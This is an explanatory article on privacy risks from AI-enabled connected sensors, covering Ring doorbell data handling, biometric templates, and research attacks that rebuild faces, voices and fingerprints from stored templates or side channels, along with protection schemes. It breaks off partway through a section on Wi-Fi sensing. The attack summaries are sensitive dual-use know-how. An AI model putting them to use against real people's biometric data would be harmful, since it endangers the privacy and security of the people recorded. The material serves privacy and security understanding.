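# Privacy risks from biometric and other personal data collected by AI-enabled Internet of Things sensors

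## What connected sensors record and where the data goes

The Internet of Things (IoT) is the collective name for everyday objects with sensors and software that exchange data over a network, such as doorbells, loudspeakers, locks, watches, vacuum cleaners and thermostats. *IoT device*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term broadly enough to include any object with at least one sensor or actuator and at least one network interface, such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. NIST also counts the back end, typically a cloud service that stores or processes the data, as part of an IoT product. The back end matters more for privacy than the breadth of the device definition, because machines the household never sees handle much of its data.

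A connected sensor is a camera, microphone, fingerprint reader, radio or motion sensor whose data can leave the device over a network. Some of this data is biometric, meaning that it measures a person's body or behaviour in ways that can be used to recognise them, such as by their face, voice, fingerprints or gait. Much of the rest is personal but not biometric, such as a home's floor plan or the hours when it is empty. Some of the data is about bystanders, people recorded by a device that someone else owns.

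The network-equipment maker Ericsson estimates in its *IoT connections outlook* that there were 22.3 billion connections worldwide at the end of 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion for 2031. Of the 2025 total, 17.5 billion were short-range connections, which Ericsson (2025) defines as largely Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, Zigbee and similar radio links of up to about 100 metres. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated a similar 21.1 billion devices for the same date and attributed 45% of them to enterprises. Both totals include many devices in factories or on shipping containers that record little about anybody, so neither shows how many cameras or microphones are connected.

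Artificial intelligence can analyze recordings that nobody would watch, such as six months of doorbell video. *Artificial Intelligence of Things* (Siam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which sensors collect images, sound, radio signals or movement, models classify the data or detect anomalies, and the network transmits the data or the result. The result can be a person's name. For example, Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, offers a face-recognition feature called Familiar Faces, which is off until the owner enables it. Once an owner has tagged a face, the phone alert changes from "person detected" to "Emma at Front Door", according to a letter from Amazon (2025) to US Senator Edward Markey.

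Other models return a category, such as walking, falling or waving. One system in the survey by Siam and colleagues tracks a whole arm from a single motion sensor on the wrist and recognises gestures with 92.7% precision. Companies also make predictions about their customers. Ring's *US State Law Disclosures* lists "inference data", such as a customer's likely interest in particular Ring products. Perhaps the largest change is that archives become searchable. Ring advertises a search over up to 180 days of recorded events, with "Man carrying a birthday cake" as a sample query.

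### What each device records

Video doorbells collect more than video. Ring's *Australia Privacy Notice* (2020) also covers audio, motion, temperature and ambient light, along with the place of installation and details of the home Wi-Fi network. The Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* reports that its reviewer could not set up a recent model without entering a home address. It also cites a BBC request for personal data showing that Ring logs when somebody rings the bell, when the owner speaks to a visitor remotely and when the owner zooms in on a clip. These logs are not biometric, but a few months of them give a fair record of a household's activity. Indoor cameras also record the people who live there, including children.

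A smart speaker keeps its microphones on while software on the device checks the sound for a wake word. The device usually sends the audio that follows to the maker's servers, which turn it into text and act on it. The recording contains the user's words and voice, and often sound from the television and other people in the room. When the device mistakes another sound for the wake word, it sends speech that nobody meant for it.

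Fingerprint locks store a template for each person allowed to enter. A template is the list of numbers or features that software computes from a face, voice or fingerprint and stores for later comparison. Many of these locks also record who opened the door and when, and an owner can usually read that log on a phone. Robot vacuums build a floor plan to navigate, and models with cameras also photograph the rooms. Their cleaning schedule may reveal when the residents are out.

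Wearables such as watches and fitness bands measure movement and pulse, and many also record location. People wear them all day and often all night, so they record more continuously than a doorbell does. Smart glasses have a camera and microphones, and people wear them in streets, shops and other people's homes, so most of the people they record are likely to be bystanders.

In their survey, Siam and colleagues rate the intrusiveness of vision and sound sensing as high and that of motion and radio sensing as low. This ranking is more convincing for raw motion and radio data, which a person cannot interpret by eye, than for data a model has processed. The survey describes a Wi-Fi system that reconstructs a moving human body in three dimensions with an average joint error of 2.4 centimetres, and it lists the ability to penetrate walls as a strength of radio sensing.

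### One doorbell clip, from sensor to third party

Ring's white paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes the company's video system in detail, which makes Ring a useful example. The paper is Ring's own account of its product, and the details vary from maker to maker, but the data passes through much the same stages in other makers' systems.

Ring records video for customers with a subscription or free trial when the doorbell detects motion, somebody presses the button or the owner opens the live view. Ring says it stores no video without a subscription. The Mozilla Foundation reviewer found that registering a first camera automatically starts a 30-day trial, so new owners will not notice the difference at first.

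The doorbell's firmware (its built-in software) compresses the picture into frames. On newer models it also encrypts each frame before transmission, with a key that changes every five minutes. Older models lack the hardware for this, so Ring applies this encryption only once the video reaches its servers, and ordinary transport encryption protects it on the way. The owner does not control the firmware. According to the Mozilla review, Ring installs updates as soon as the doorbell joins the Wi-Fi network, so the device's behaviour can change after purchase.

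The home router then passes the frames to the internet but cannot read them. Anyone able to watch the traffic can still see that the doorbell has started sending and roughly how much data it is sending.

Access to video stored in the maker's cloud depends on who holds the encryption keys. Under Ring's older default, the company encrypted stored video, but its cloud services could decrypt it for as long as it existed. Amazon scheduled a phased replacement from September 2026, and accounts that have not yet moved remain on the old default. In the new design, each camera has an encryption group that includes the owner's phones and a "cloud member" representing Ring's services. Every member can compute the keys for the camera's video. Ring's copy is held in an enclave, an isolated computing environment that staff cannot log in to. When a feature such as video search needs a clip, its service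 fetches the key, decrypts and analyses the clip, and wipes the key from memory. Once a key is 24 hours old, Ring overwrites the secret used to compute it with the output of a one-way function, after which nobody can recompute the key from Ring's records.

If the system works as Ring describes, the 24-hour limit on video keys restricts later access, and an intruder who copied Ring's storage would find last week's clips unreadable. The limit gives less protection during the first day, because the services that analyse the video do not have to run inside the enclave. Ring lists that change among the improvements it is exploring. The limit also does not shorten how long the results of the analysis are kept. Ring (2025) confirmed to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, that face recognition happens in the cloud and not on the doorbell. According to Amazon, the reference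 data for a face that an owner has named stays until the owner deletes it. For unnamed faces, the company has given two different periods. Amazon gave 30 days in its letter, while Ring told the EFF that it removes the data if the person does not reappear within the customer's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days.

An owner can instead choose end-to-end encryption, which removes the cloud member so that Ring never holds the keys. The owner then loses video search, shared users and other features that need Ring to process the video. Ring's servers would still store each frame with metadata such as a timestamp, which is enough to show when something set off the camera.

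How long the clip is stored depends on the owner's settings. Consumer Reports found a default of 180 days for subscribers' videos and 14 days for snapshots, and owners could choose shorter periods. Footage can also remain after a customer expects it to be deleted. The Mozilla review describes a January 2026 abduction in Arizona in which investigators recovered footage from a Google Nest doorbell whose owner had no paid subscription. The video came from "residual data located in backend systems".

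The phone app works out the key, decrypts the clip and plays it. If the clip is more than a day old, the app first gives Ring the key so that its servers can adapt the video to the connection, and Ring then discards the key. Lasting keys therefore remain only on the customer's side, on phones, tablets and browsers, with recovery material in an Apple or Google account and, by default on compatible models, on the camera itself.

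From there the clip can reach other people. Shared users can view and download recordings on their own devices, though the new encryption prevents them from opening anything recorded before they joined. Creating a share link makes a separate copy in the cloud, which anyone with the link can view and download. Owners can also post clips to Neighbors, Ring's neighbourhood feed, or give them to a local police agency that asks for footage. The Mozilla reviewer notes that owners cannot compel the deletion of footage shared in either of these two ways. Ring's encryption does not protect clips once they leave its system.

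### Where the data can leak, and to whom

*PTMF*, a framework for analysing privacy threats (Alalade and Matrawy, 2025), lists four places where an attacker can get at an IoT system: the device, the communication link, the data storage, and the user or the user's own device. With a doorbell, an attacker can also get at copies of its recordings that other people hold.

| Place | What is there | Who could take it |
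|---|---|---|
| Doorbell | Live picture and sound, Wi-Fi details, sometimes a recovery key | An intruder who exploits a flaw; the maker, through an update |
| Home network and internet link | Encrypted video; timing and volume of traffic | Someone on the same Wi-Fi; the internet provider |
| Maker's cloud | Stored clips, timestamps, face templates, account details | An intruder; staff and contractors; the state, by legal demand |
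| Phone, tablet or browser | Decrypted clips and lasting keys | Another member of the household; a thief; malicious software |
| Recipients of shared clips | Copies outside the owner's control | Anyone to whom the recipient passes them |

*Digital Privacy in IoT* (Girija, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) lists cybercriminals, companies and governments as the main parties that gather personal data from IoT devices. Companies receive the data in the ordinary course of business, so the risk lies in what their staff and contractors are allowed to open. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that Ring had failed to restrict this access. Governments can compel a company to disclose any data it can read, so where the encryption keys are kept matters as much for police requests as for attacks by cybercriminals.

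Members of a household often both take each other's data and have their own taken. *Privacy Preservation Techniques (PPTs) in IoT Systems* (Alalade and Matrawy, 2025) uses the term "group privacy" for the interests of people such as a smart-home owner's family. One adult usually sets up the account and can then see, without breaking in, when a partner comes home or who visits a teenager. Technical protections against outsiders may not help against someone in the household. Ring's camera-based recovery requires a person to stand near the camera, which helps keep out a hacker abroad but not someone who lives in the house, although that person would still need to get into the owner's account.

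It is hard to establish how often each kind of threat actor succeeds. Alalade and Matrawy wanted to study real breaches for their framework, but such datasets are not public because the records are sensitive, so their ranking of threat actors is based on a survey of expert opinion.

### Why biometric data is a special case

People can replace a leaked password, but they have only one face, one voice and at most ten fingerprints. These change slowly if at all, so a stolen measurement can stay useful for decades. Engineers can cancel a stolen template by changing how the system computes templates, but the person's face stays the same. A thief may not need the template, because anyone with a clear enough clip of a face or voice can compute a new one. A leak of ordinary video can therefore also be a leak of biometric data.

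Biometric data also links records that would otherwise stay separate. A person can use a different password for every account but has the same face everywhere, so face-comparison software can connect a clip from a clinic's entrance with one from a private house even if the two share no name or account number. Girija and colleagues warn that profiling from linked records can expose sensitive facts about a person's identity and private life, and lead to discrimination. The EFF asked Ring whether it could identify every camera that had detected a given face if the police compelled it to. Ring answered "No", but that limit comes from how Ring built its service, and the data itself would allow such a search.

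A camera or microphone can collect biometric data from people who have no dealings with the device's maker. A fingerprint reader works only when someone touches it, but a doorbell camera can capture the face of almost anyone who comes to the door. Ring's terms of service (2025) make the owner responsible for any consent or notice that the law requires for recording other people or recognising their faces. Amazon advises people who appear in somebody else's recording to contact the device's owner if they want it deleted. That may work for a family friend, but a courier who delivers to a hundred houses a day would have to ask at each one, and cannot tell from the pavement which cameras have face recognition switched on.

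## How faces, voices and fingerprints become templates, and how templates are protected

Face-recognition software identifies someone at the door by comparing templates rather than the photographs themselves. It converts the new picture into a template and measures how close that template is to those it computed earlier for people the owner has named. Features such as Ring's Familiar Faces need this kind of comparison, as do fingerprint locks and speakers that distinguish household members by voice.

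### From a picture to a template

Face recognition begins with detection, in which a neural network scans each frame and returns a box around every face, usually with the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. The software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the eyes always fall in the same place. Without alignment, a visitor who tilts their head or stands further back could look like somebody else at the next stage.

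A larger neural network, the feature extractor, turns the aligned picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. ArcFace and FaceNet, two extractors that researchers often use, commonly output 512 numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network on photographs of many people until vectors from pictures of the same person point in nearly the same direction and those from pictures of different people point in different directions. The numbers together describe the face and form the template, and no single number represents a feature such as the width of the nose.

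To compare two templates, software usually computes their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) / (|a| |b|)

Most systems scale every vector to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the sum remains. For example, in vectors of two numbers instead of 512, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

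The software accepts a match when the similarity passes a threshold. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, set thresholds for ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of 13,233 photographs. At their stricter setting, two vectors counted as the same person if the squared distance between them was below 1.18. For vectors of length 1, that means a cosine above 0.41, or an angle of less than about 66 degrees. Such an angle is unusually small in 512 dimensions, where two directions picked at random almost always lie within a few degrees of a right angle. About one in 1,000 comparisons between different people passed at this setting. At a looser threshold, equivalent to a cosine of 0.28, about one in 100 did.

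### Verification, identification and their errors

A phone that unlocks for its owner performs verification, a one-to-one check of a claimed identity, while a doorbell that names visitors performs identification, a one-to-many search. According to *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025), an identification system finds the enrolled template closest to the new one and returns the enrolled person's identity if the two are close enough, or "reject" if they are not.

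Both tasks can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so judging a system's accuracy requires both rates.

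In identification, the number of enrolled people matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a household has enrolled 50 faces and its doorbell has a false match rate of 0.001 per comparison. The chance that all 50 comparisons are correct for a stranger is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%, so the doorbell has about a 4.9% chance of naming the stranger as someone the family knows. If 100 strangers pass the camera in a day, about five of them will get a wrong name. With a million enrolled faces, the same threshold would produce about 1,000 false matches for every stranger, which is why large systems need far stricter thresholds.

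The calculation assumes that the 50 comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one enrolled face does not affect the chance of a match with another. Real comparisons are not independent, because a stranger who resembles one of two enrolled sisters probably resembles the other. At the assumed rate of 0.001 per comparison, the chance of at least one false match still cannot exceed 50 × 0.001, or 5%, but the errors may fall repeatedly on the same people. A neighbour who looks like an enrolled cousin may be given the wrong name every day, while most passers-by never are. The assumed rate is also an average over a set of test photographs, and the actual rate could be much higher on a dark porch or in a family of lookalikes.

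False match rates measure how often a system accepts ordinary strangers, but a deliberate attacker can get in much more often. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2023), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, adjusted speech recordings to resemble as many speakers as possible. At a threshold meant to let through 1% of impostors, these "master voices" matched on average 69% of the women and 38% of the men enrolled in the target system.

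### What differs for voices and fingerprints

Voice recognition software measures how the sound's energy spreads across frequencies in short slices of time. A neural network then condenses the slices into one speaker vector that depends as little as possible on the words spoken. A three-second clip at 16,000 samples a second contains 48,000 numbers, while the vector contains only a few hundred. The remaining steps are the same as for faces. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that scale the vector to length 1, compute a cosine similarity and apply a threshold. Engineers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. A system that protects a bank account would normally use a stricter threshold.

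Fingerprint software has traditionally worked from minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. The template lists each point's position, direction and type. To compare two prints, the software shifts and rotates one list over the other and counts the points that coincide. Small sensors in phones and locks capture only part of a fingertip, so the software often compares partial prints, which contain fewer points and are more likely to match by chance. Some newer systems use a neural network to produce a vector, as face recognition does.

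### Rebuilding a face or voice from a template

Companies often present templates as the private alternative to photographs, and some rules encourage this. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) quotes a Chinese regulation that bars organisations from storing raw face images unless the law requires it or the person gives separate consent. However, *DiffMI* (2025) reports that operators frequently store face vectors unencrypted because they consider them "non-sensitive".

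Experiments have shown that software can turn a face vector back into a face, which makes the vector sensitive. The usual attack, template inversion, requires a stolen template and the ability to run pictures through the extractor that made it. The attacker feeds in thousands of public photographs, collects the resulting vectors and trains a second network to turn vectors back into pictures. The attacker does not need to know how the extractor works internally.

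Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained such a network on 70,000 public photographs with a single consumer graphics card and tested it on LFW. With the threshold set to accept 0.1% of impostors, faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates matched the photograph used to make the template 99% of the time and other photographs of the same person 57% of the time. The second figure is a better measure of the privacy risk, because it is closer to what happens when somebody runs a rebuilt face against a different database.

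Until recently, attackers had difficulty reconstructing faces from stolen templates if they did not know which extractor had produced them. Shen and colleagues tested four earlier inversion methods, trained on ArcFace, on templates from other extractors, and the methods succeeded about as often as chance. Their own network combines five sub-networks, each trained on a different family of templates. On six extractors it had not been trained on, it produced faces that matched the original photograph 25% to 37% of the time and other photographs of the same person 15% to 17% of the time, again at the 0.1% setting. Those rates are much lower than for a known extractor, but high enough that a company cannot rely on keeping its extractor secret.

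A rebuilt face that recognition software accepts as a match may still look wrong to a person. LBFTI addresses this by generating the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth separately before joining them to the skin and background. In a survey, 85% of participants judged its pictures closer to the originals than those of competing methods. The survey only compared methods, so it doesn't show how often a guard or a neighbour would mistake the rebuilt face for the real one. An attacker may not need the complete template, either. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) rebuilt faces from partial templates and from protected ones.

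Attacks on voice recognition took longer to develop, because ordinary voice-cloning software only loosely reproduces the features that recognition systems measure. Hwang and colleagues retrained a text-to-speech model so that speech generated from a speaker vector would give nearly the same vector when fed back into the recogniser. They then attacked five open-source systems without any recording of the victim. The attacker submits 50 prepared clips under the victim's name, notes the similarity score for each, solves a set of linear equations to estimate the victim's vector, and uses the model to generate speech from it. At the equal-error threshold, a single generated clip succeeded 62% to 92% of the time, depending on the system. At a stricter threshold, the range was 17% to 60%. When the attacker kept adjusting the clip according to the scores, the attack succeeded against every system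 for all 100 target recordings sampled, after an average of about 300 attempts at the looser threshold and 800 at the stricter one.

Someone who stole the stored vectors would not need the 50 clips if they could also obtain or imitate the extractor. But the experiments did not test the method against a commercial product's defences, because providers' policies ruled out tests on their services. They also did not include liveness detection, which checks that a living person is speaking. The face experiments likewise gave the rebuilt pictures to recognition software as files, which is easier than fooling a phone's depth sensor with a printout. Liveness checks and depth sensors protect the device or account, but they do not keep a person anonymous once someone has rebuilt a recognisable picture of their face.

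Researchers have reconstructed fingerprints from lists of minutiae, which engineers long assumed was impossible, and commercial matchers accepted nearly all of the reconstructions. When prints are rebuilt from neural-network templates, the network that made the template often accepts them, but other matchers do so much less often.

### Fingerprints captured without the template

An attacker may be able to obtain a fingerprint without touching the sensor or the stored record. *PrintListener* (2024) describes an attack that uses the faint noise of a finger sliding across a touchscreen, which a phone's microphone can pick up during a voice or video call. The software infers general features of the ridge pattern from the sound, then generates a sequence of artificial prints that have those features and each match many people. Tom's Hardware's *Your fingerprints can be recreated from the sounds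 made when you swipe* reports that, in the researchers' tests, the attack matched up to 27.9% of partial prints and 9.3% of complete ones within five attempts, on a system set to accept 0.01% of impostors.

An attacker trying five random fingers would get past that system about 0.05% of the time, so the sound gives the attacker a large advantage. But it doesn't provide a copy of the victim's fingerprint, and the artificial prints would be of little use for identifying someone in a database.

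Fingerprint readers under phone screens also leak information through their electromagnetic emissions. In *Recovering Fingerprints from In-Display Fingerprint Sensors via Electromagnetic Side Channel*, Ni, Zhang and Zhao reconstructed an image of the print from emissions recorded while somebody unlocked the phone. In 50 complete spoofing attacks on five phone models, the best reconstruction succeeded 24% of the time, and one of the best three succeeded 54% of the time. *EMPalm* (2026) applied the same principle to palm readers. Four recognition models accepted its recovered images of palm prints and veins in 65% of attempts on average. The recording equipment has to be close to the reader while it is being used, so these attacks are more plausible at a shared entrance than against a phone in someone's pocket.

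### What template protection has to achieve

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets the requirements for protecting stored templates. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, summarise them as irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly recover the original biometric features from the protected record. Unlinkability means nobody can tell whether records in two systems come from the same person. Renewability means the operator can cancel a stolen record and issue a different one from the same face or finger. *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) adds that protection should not make recognition less accurate.

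Biometric templates can't be protected by hashing, as passwords are. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and checks that the two hashes match. This check would fail for biometrics because two readings of the same face are never quite the same, and a cryptographic hash turns even a tiny difference in its input into a completely different output. Templates can be encrypted instead, but with ordinary encryption the system must decrypt the template for every comparison, so the key has to be available wherever the matching happens. The methods below are attempts to compare similar but non-identical templates without exposing them.

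### Cancelable templates

To make a cancelable template, the system distorts the vector with a transformation that depends on a secret, often called a token, and stores only the result. It applies the same transformation to new readings and compares the distorted versions. If someone steals the database, the operator issues new tokens and computes new templates.

BioHashing, a well-known example, uses the token to generate a set of random directions, measures how far the face vector extends along each, and records a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the result is above a cut-off. Index-of-Max hashing measures the vector along several random directions at a time and stores only which one gave the largest value. Both methods give similar faces similar codes, so the system can still tolerate small differences between readings.

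Attackers exploit the same similarity. Suppose a stored Index-of-Max code shows that the third of 16 projections was the largest. Anyone who knows the token then has 15 inequalities that the original face vector must satisfy, and each further code adds 15 more. *Interpretable security analysis of cancellable biometrics using constrained-optimized similarity-based attack* (2020) uses constraints like these to compute a substitute vector that the system accepts, even though it can differ from the original. With long codes, the method did better than an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm to search by trial and error.

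Much therefore depends on the token staying secret. *Ranking Based Locality Sensitive Hashing Enabled Cancelable Biometrics* (2017), which introduced Index-of-Max hashing, points out that other researchers had already partly or fully inverted some supposedly non-invertible transformations. It also criticises the accuracy figures for BioHashing, which look excellent when every user has their own secret token, because the token helps to distinguish users, but much worse when an impostor has stolen one. Researchers attacked Index-of-Max hashing itself within three years. *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* (2019) includes a linkability test in which the attacker has two templates and both sets of secret parameters, and must decide whether the templates belong to the same person.

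A newer approach changes the extractor instead of distorting its output. *Deep CNN Face Matchers* trains several equally accurate networks and switches a person to another one after a breach. Its claim that templates from different networks can't be linked assumes that the attacker doesn't know in detail how the networks were trained. That assumption looks weaker after the GMoE-FTI experiments, in which a single inversion network reconstructed some faces from the templates of extractors that weren't used in its training. Replacing the extractor makes a stolen template useless for logging in, but the thief may still be able to reconstruct a face from it.

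Templates compact enough for cheap hardware can be much less accurate. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) reduces a face to 64 or 128 bits, few enough for a smart card to store and compare. The method rotates the face vector before converting it to bits. This rotation serves as the token, and changing it renews the template. In a test on 412 pictures of 55 people, the 128-bit version accepted 83.6% of genuine comparisons at a false match rate of 1%, but only 65.5% at 0.1%, which means rejecting the rightful user about one time in three. The test set is so small that the 64-bit version did better at the 0.1% rate, accepting 70.9%, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

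Ordinary hashing would work if software could extract exactly the same bits from a face every time. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) tries to achieve this with a set of trained classifiers. The system combines their output T with an application-specific string I using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and stores only the hash h(T ⊕ I). To renew the record, the operator picks a new string I′ and stores h(T ⊕ I′), without retraining anything. However, one wrong bit in T locks the user out.

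### Fuzzy commitment

Fuzzy commitment, which Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed in 1999, uses an error-correcting code to correct the wrong bits. Such codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors that occur in transit. In fuzzy commitment, the errors are the differences between two readings of the same finger or face.

In a small example, the system picks a random key, 10, and encodes it by writing each bit three times. The table shows what happens to the key and the readings at each step of enrolment and a later login attempt.

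| Stage | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Encode the key 10 | 111000 |
| Enrolment | Read the finger | 101100 |
| Enrolment | XOR the encoded key with the reading | 010100 |
| Storage | Keep this string and a hash of the key | 010100, h(10) |
| Login | Read the finger again | 100110 |
| Login | XOR the new reading with the stored string | 110010 |
| Login | Take a majority vote in each group of three | 110 → 1, 010 → 0 |
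| Login | Hash the decoded key and compare | h(10) matches |

The second reading differs from the first in the third and fifth bits. After the XOR, the same two bits of the encoded key are wrong, one in each group of three, and the majority vote corrects them. The device never stores the reading or the key. If a later reading had two errors in one group, the vote would give the wrong bit, the hashes would not match and the device would refuse entry.

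A two-bit key would be too short to use in practice, because a thief with the stored record could hash all four possible keys (00, 01, 10 and 11) and see which result matches. The thief could then encode the correct key as 111000 and XOR it with 010100 to recover the enrolment reading, 101100. A stranger could also be accepted without stealing the record, because a random reading decodes to the correct key one time in four. *Coding Solutions for the Secure Biometric Storage Problem* recommends at least 2^80 possible codewords. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about 38 million years.

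It is difficult to have so many codewords and still correct enough errors, because the more errors a code can correct, the further apart its codewords must lie and the fewer of them fit into a string of a given length. *Secure Biometrics* (2013) describes an implementation whose code expands 19 bits to 511. Such a code has 2^19 codewords, about 524,000, which a laptop could try in seconds. The same source also describes how the trade-off affects users. When the designers made matching more stringent, false accepts fell and false rejects rose.

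Even a long key helps only if the biometric readings are unpredictable. *Decodability Attack against the Fuzzy Commitment Scheme with Public Feature Transforms* (2014) gives the usual security argument that, if all readings are equally likely, an attacker must search through all codewords or reverse the hash. But in real faces and fingerprints, some patterns are common and many features vary together, so an attacker can try the likely ones first. *On fuzzy syndrome hashing with LDPC coding* (2011) had already raised this as a privacy concern, and the title of *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) states the conclusion for modern face vectors.

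*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) describes an attack that does not require searching through keys. It targets a relative of fuzzy commitment designed for faces, which derives a secret from the face and stores public helper data beside it. The attack assumes a leaked database containing both. The attacker runs public photographs through the same system and uses the results to train a network that generates a picture of a face from a leaked record. The attack succeeds if the system accepts that picture as the victim. This is a demanding scenario, since a careful operator would not store the derived secret in usable form, but template protection is meant to keep biometric data safe even when a database leaks.

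Unlinkability can also fail when two services use the same linear code, because an attacker can XOR their records. The result is a valid codeword, formed from the two encoded keys, XORed with the difference between the two readings. If both readings come from the same finger, that difference is small and the result lies close to a codeword. Records from two different people usually give a result far from any codeword, so the attacker can link a person's accounts without learning either key.

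### Matching under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the simplest kind, combining the encrypted forms of 3 and 5 gives a result that decrypts to 8. The computer can also multiply an encrypted number by an unencrypted one. These two operations are enough to compare a new face with an encrypted template, because the cosine similarity of two length-1 vectors is a sum of products.

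*IDFace* shows how this works for a large database. The enrolled templates form a table with one row of 512 numbers per person. The server encrypts the table column by column, so the first encrypted item holds everyone's first number, and so on. When a new face arrives, the server multiplies each encrypted column by the matching number from the new vector and adds the 512 results, which gives an encrypted list of everyone's similarity scores at once. A separate key server decrypts the scores, finds the highest and returns that person's position in the list if the score passes the threshold.

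Such calculations used to be impractically slow. According to Kim and colleagues, many earlier systems took hundreds of times as long as an unprotected search. Kim and colleagues removed the slow multiplications by keeping only the largest entries in each vector, replacing each with 1 or −1 according to its sign, and setting the rest to zero, so that the server only needs to add and subtract. They also packed more templates into each encrypted message. Searching a million encrypted faces then took between 126 and 753 milliseconds, or 2 to 12 times as long as an unprotected search, and the delay would hardly matter for a household with 50 faces. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on standard test sets, with the faster settings losing more.

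The protection depends on keeping the two servers separate. An attacker who breaks into the database server would find the stored templates encrypted, but could see new faces as they arrive, because those reach the server unencrypted. An attacker who controls both servers can decrypt everything. A faulty or dishonestly run server could also return a wrong result, which encryption alone cannot reveal. *BioZKFHE* (2026) therefore attaches cryptographic proofs to the encrypted results so that the other party can check them.

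The system's responses to login attempts can also leak templates. In the first of their two papers, Rahimi and colleagues rebuilt encrypted templates without the key, using only whether each attempt succeeded. Their attack relies on the fact that all the vectors the system accepts for one person lie inside a sphere centred on the stored template.

The attacker first tries different faces until the system accepts one by chance, which takes about 100 attempts at a false match rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. The accepted face gives a point inside the sphere. The attacker then picks a second point outside the sphere, in a random direction from the first, and tests the midpoint. If the system accepts the midpoint, the surface lies further out, and if not, it lies closer in. Halving the interval 20 times in this way locates a point on the surface very precisely. Three points are enough to fix the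 centre of a circle, and a sphere in 512 dimensions needs 513. The total is therefore 20 × 513 attempts plus the initial search, or about 10,360 at a false match rate of 1% and 11,260 at 0.1%.

The recovered templates were almost exact, and the researchers then generated faces from them. At the 0.1% setting, these faces matched the original photograph at least 99% of the time. They matched a different photograph of the same person 77% of the time when rebuilt from ArcFace templates and 95% of the time when rebuilt from FaceNet templates. When a different extractor was used for the comparison with a different photograph, the rates were 55% for ArcFace and 34% for FaceNet.

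Their later paper cuts the number of attempts to about 2,000 by using a face-generating model to rule out vectors that don't match any plausible face. If the system reveals similarity scores and the attacker can choose the queries, about 50 attempts are enough. The researchers argue that the weakness affects any protection method that preserves recognition accuracy, because such a method has to accept and reject nearly the same vectors as the unprotected system. The geometric argument is sound, but the attack depends on access that many products do not give. The attacker must be able to submit vectors they made themselves, for instance by controlling the sensor or its software, and the system must allow thousands of attempts. At five attempts a day, 2,000 would take more than a year. Limiting attempts and withholding scores take far fewer resources than homomorphic encryption, and a system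 that uses encryption still needs both measures.

Someone who steals a device that works offline may get both its templates and the secrets that protect them. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) considers aid workers who check identities on inexpensive phones without a network connection. It treats as realistic an attacker who steals the device, gains full control of it and learns the algorithms and all the secrets. A fingerprint lock on an outside door faces a similar risk. If the lock does all its own matching, it holds both the encrypted templates and the means to use them. There is no second server to hold the key, so the templates are only as safe as the chip that stores it.

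## How Wi-Fi and other indirect signals identify people

Template protection covers only the biometric data that a company sets out to collect. Anyone who walks through a home router's Wi-Fi signal changes it, and software can learn to recognise people from those changes. Data from fitness trackers and even encrypted network traffic can also identify people without recording a face, a voice or a fingerprint.

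### How a body changes a radio signal

A radio wave can bounce off a person, bend around them or pass through them at a different speed, as Han, Yang and colleagues explain in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025). Some of a router's signal reaches a laptop directly, and some arrives slightly later after bouncing off walls, furniture and people. The laptop receives the sum of all these waves. Waves that arrive in step reinforce one another, while waves half a cycle apart partly cancel. At 5 GHz a full cycle is about 6 centimetres long, so a reflected path that grows by 3 centimetres can turn reinforcement into cancellation. As a person walks, their legs, arms and torso change many of these paths in a rhythm that depends on their build and gait.

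Wi-Fi receivers measure these effects constantly, because they need to correct for them. Wi-Fi spreads each transmission over many narrow frequencies, called subcarriers, and every packet begins with a pattern that the receiver already knows. If x is the known pattern on one subcarrier and y is what arrives, then

y = Hx + noise

and the receiver can estimate H. This table of numbers records how much the signal weakened and how far its phase shifted between each pair of sending and receiving antennas. The values of H for all subcarriers make up the channel state information (CSI), and a series of CSI measurements shows how the surroundings changed over time.

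CSI normally stays inside the Wi-Fi chip. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) point out in *BFId* that reading it requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few network cards. The card researchers use most often came out in 2008. Todt et al. cite a 2023 finding that fewer than 6% of Wi-Fi devices in use allowed CSI extraction.

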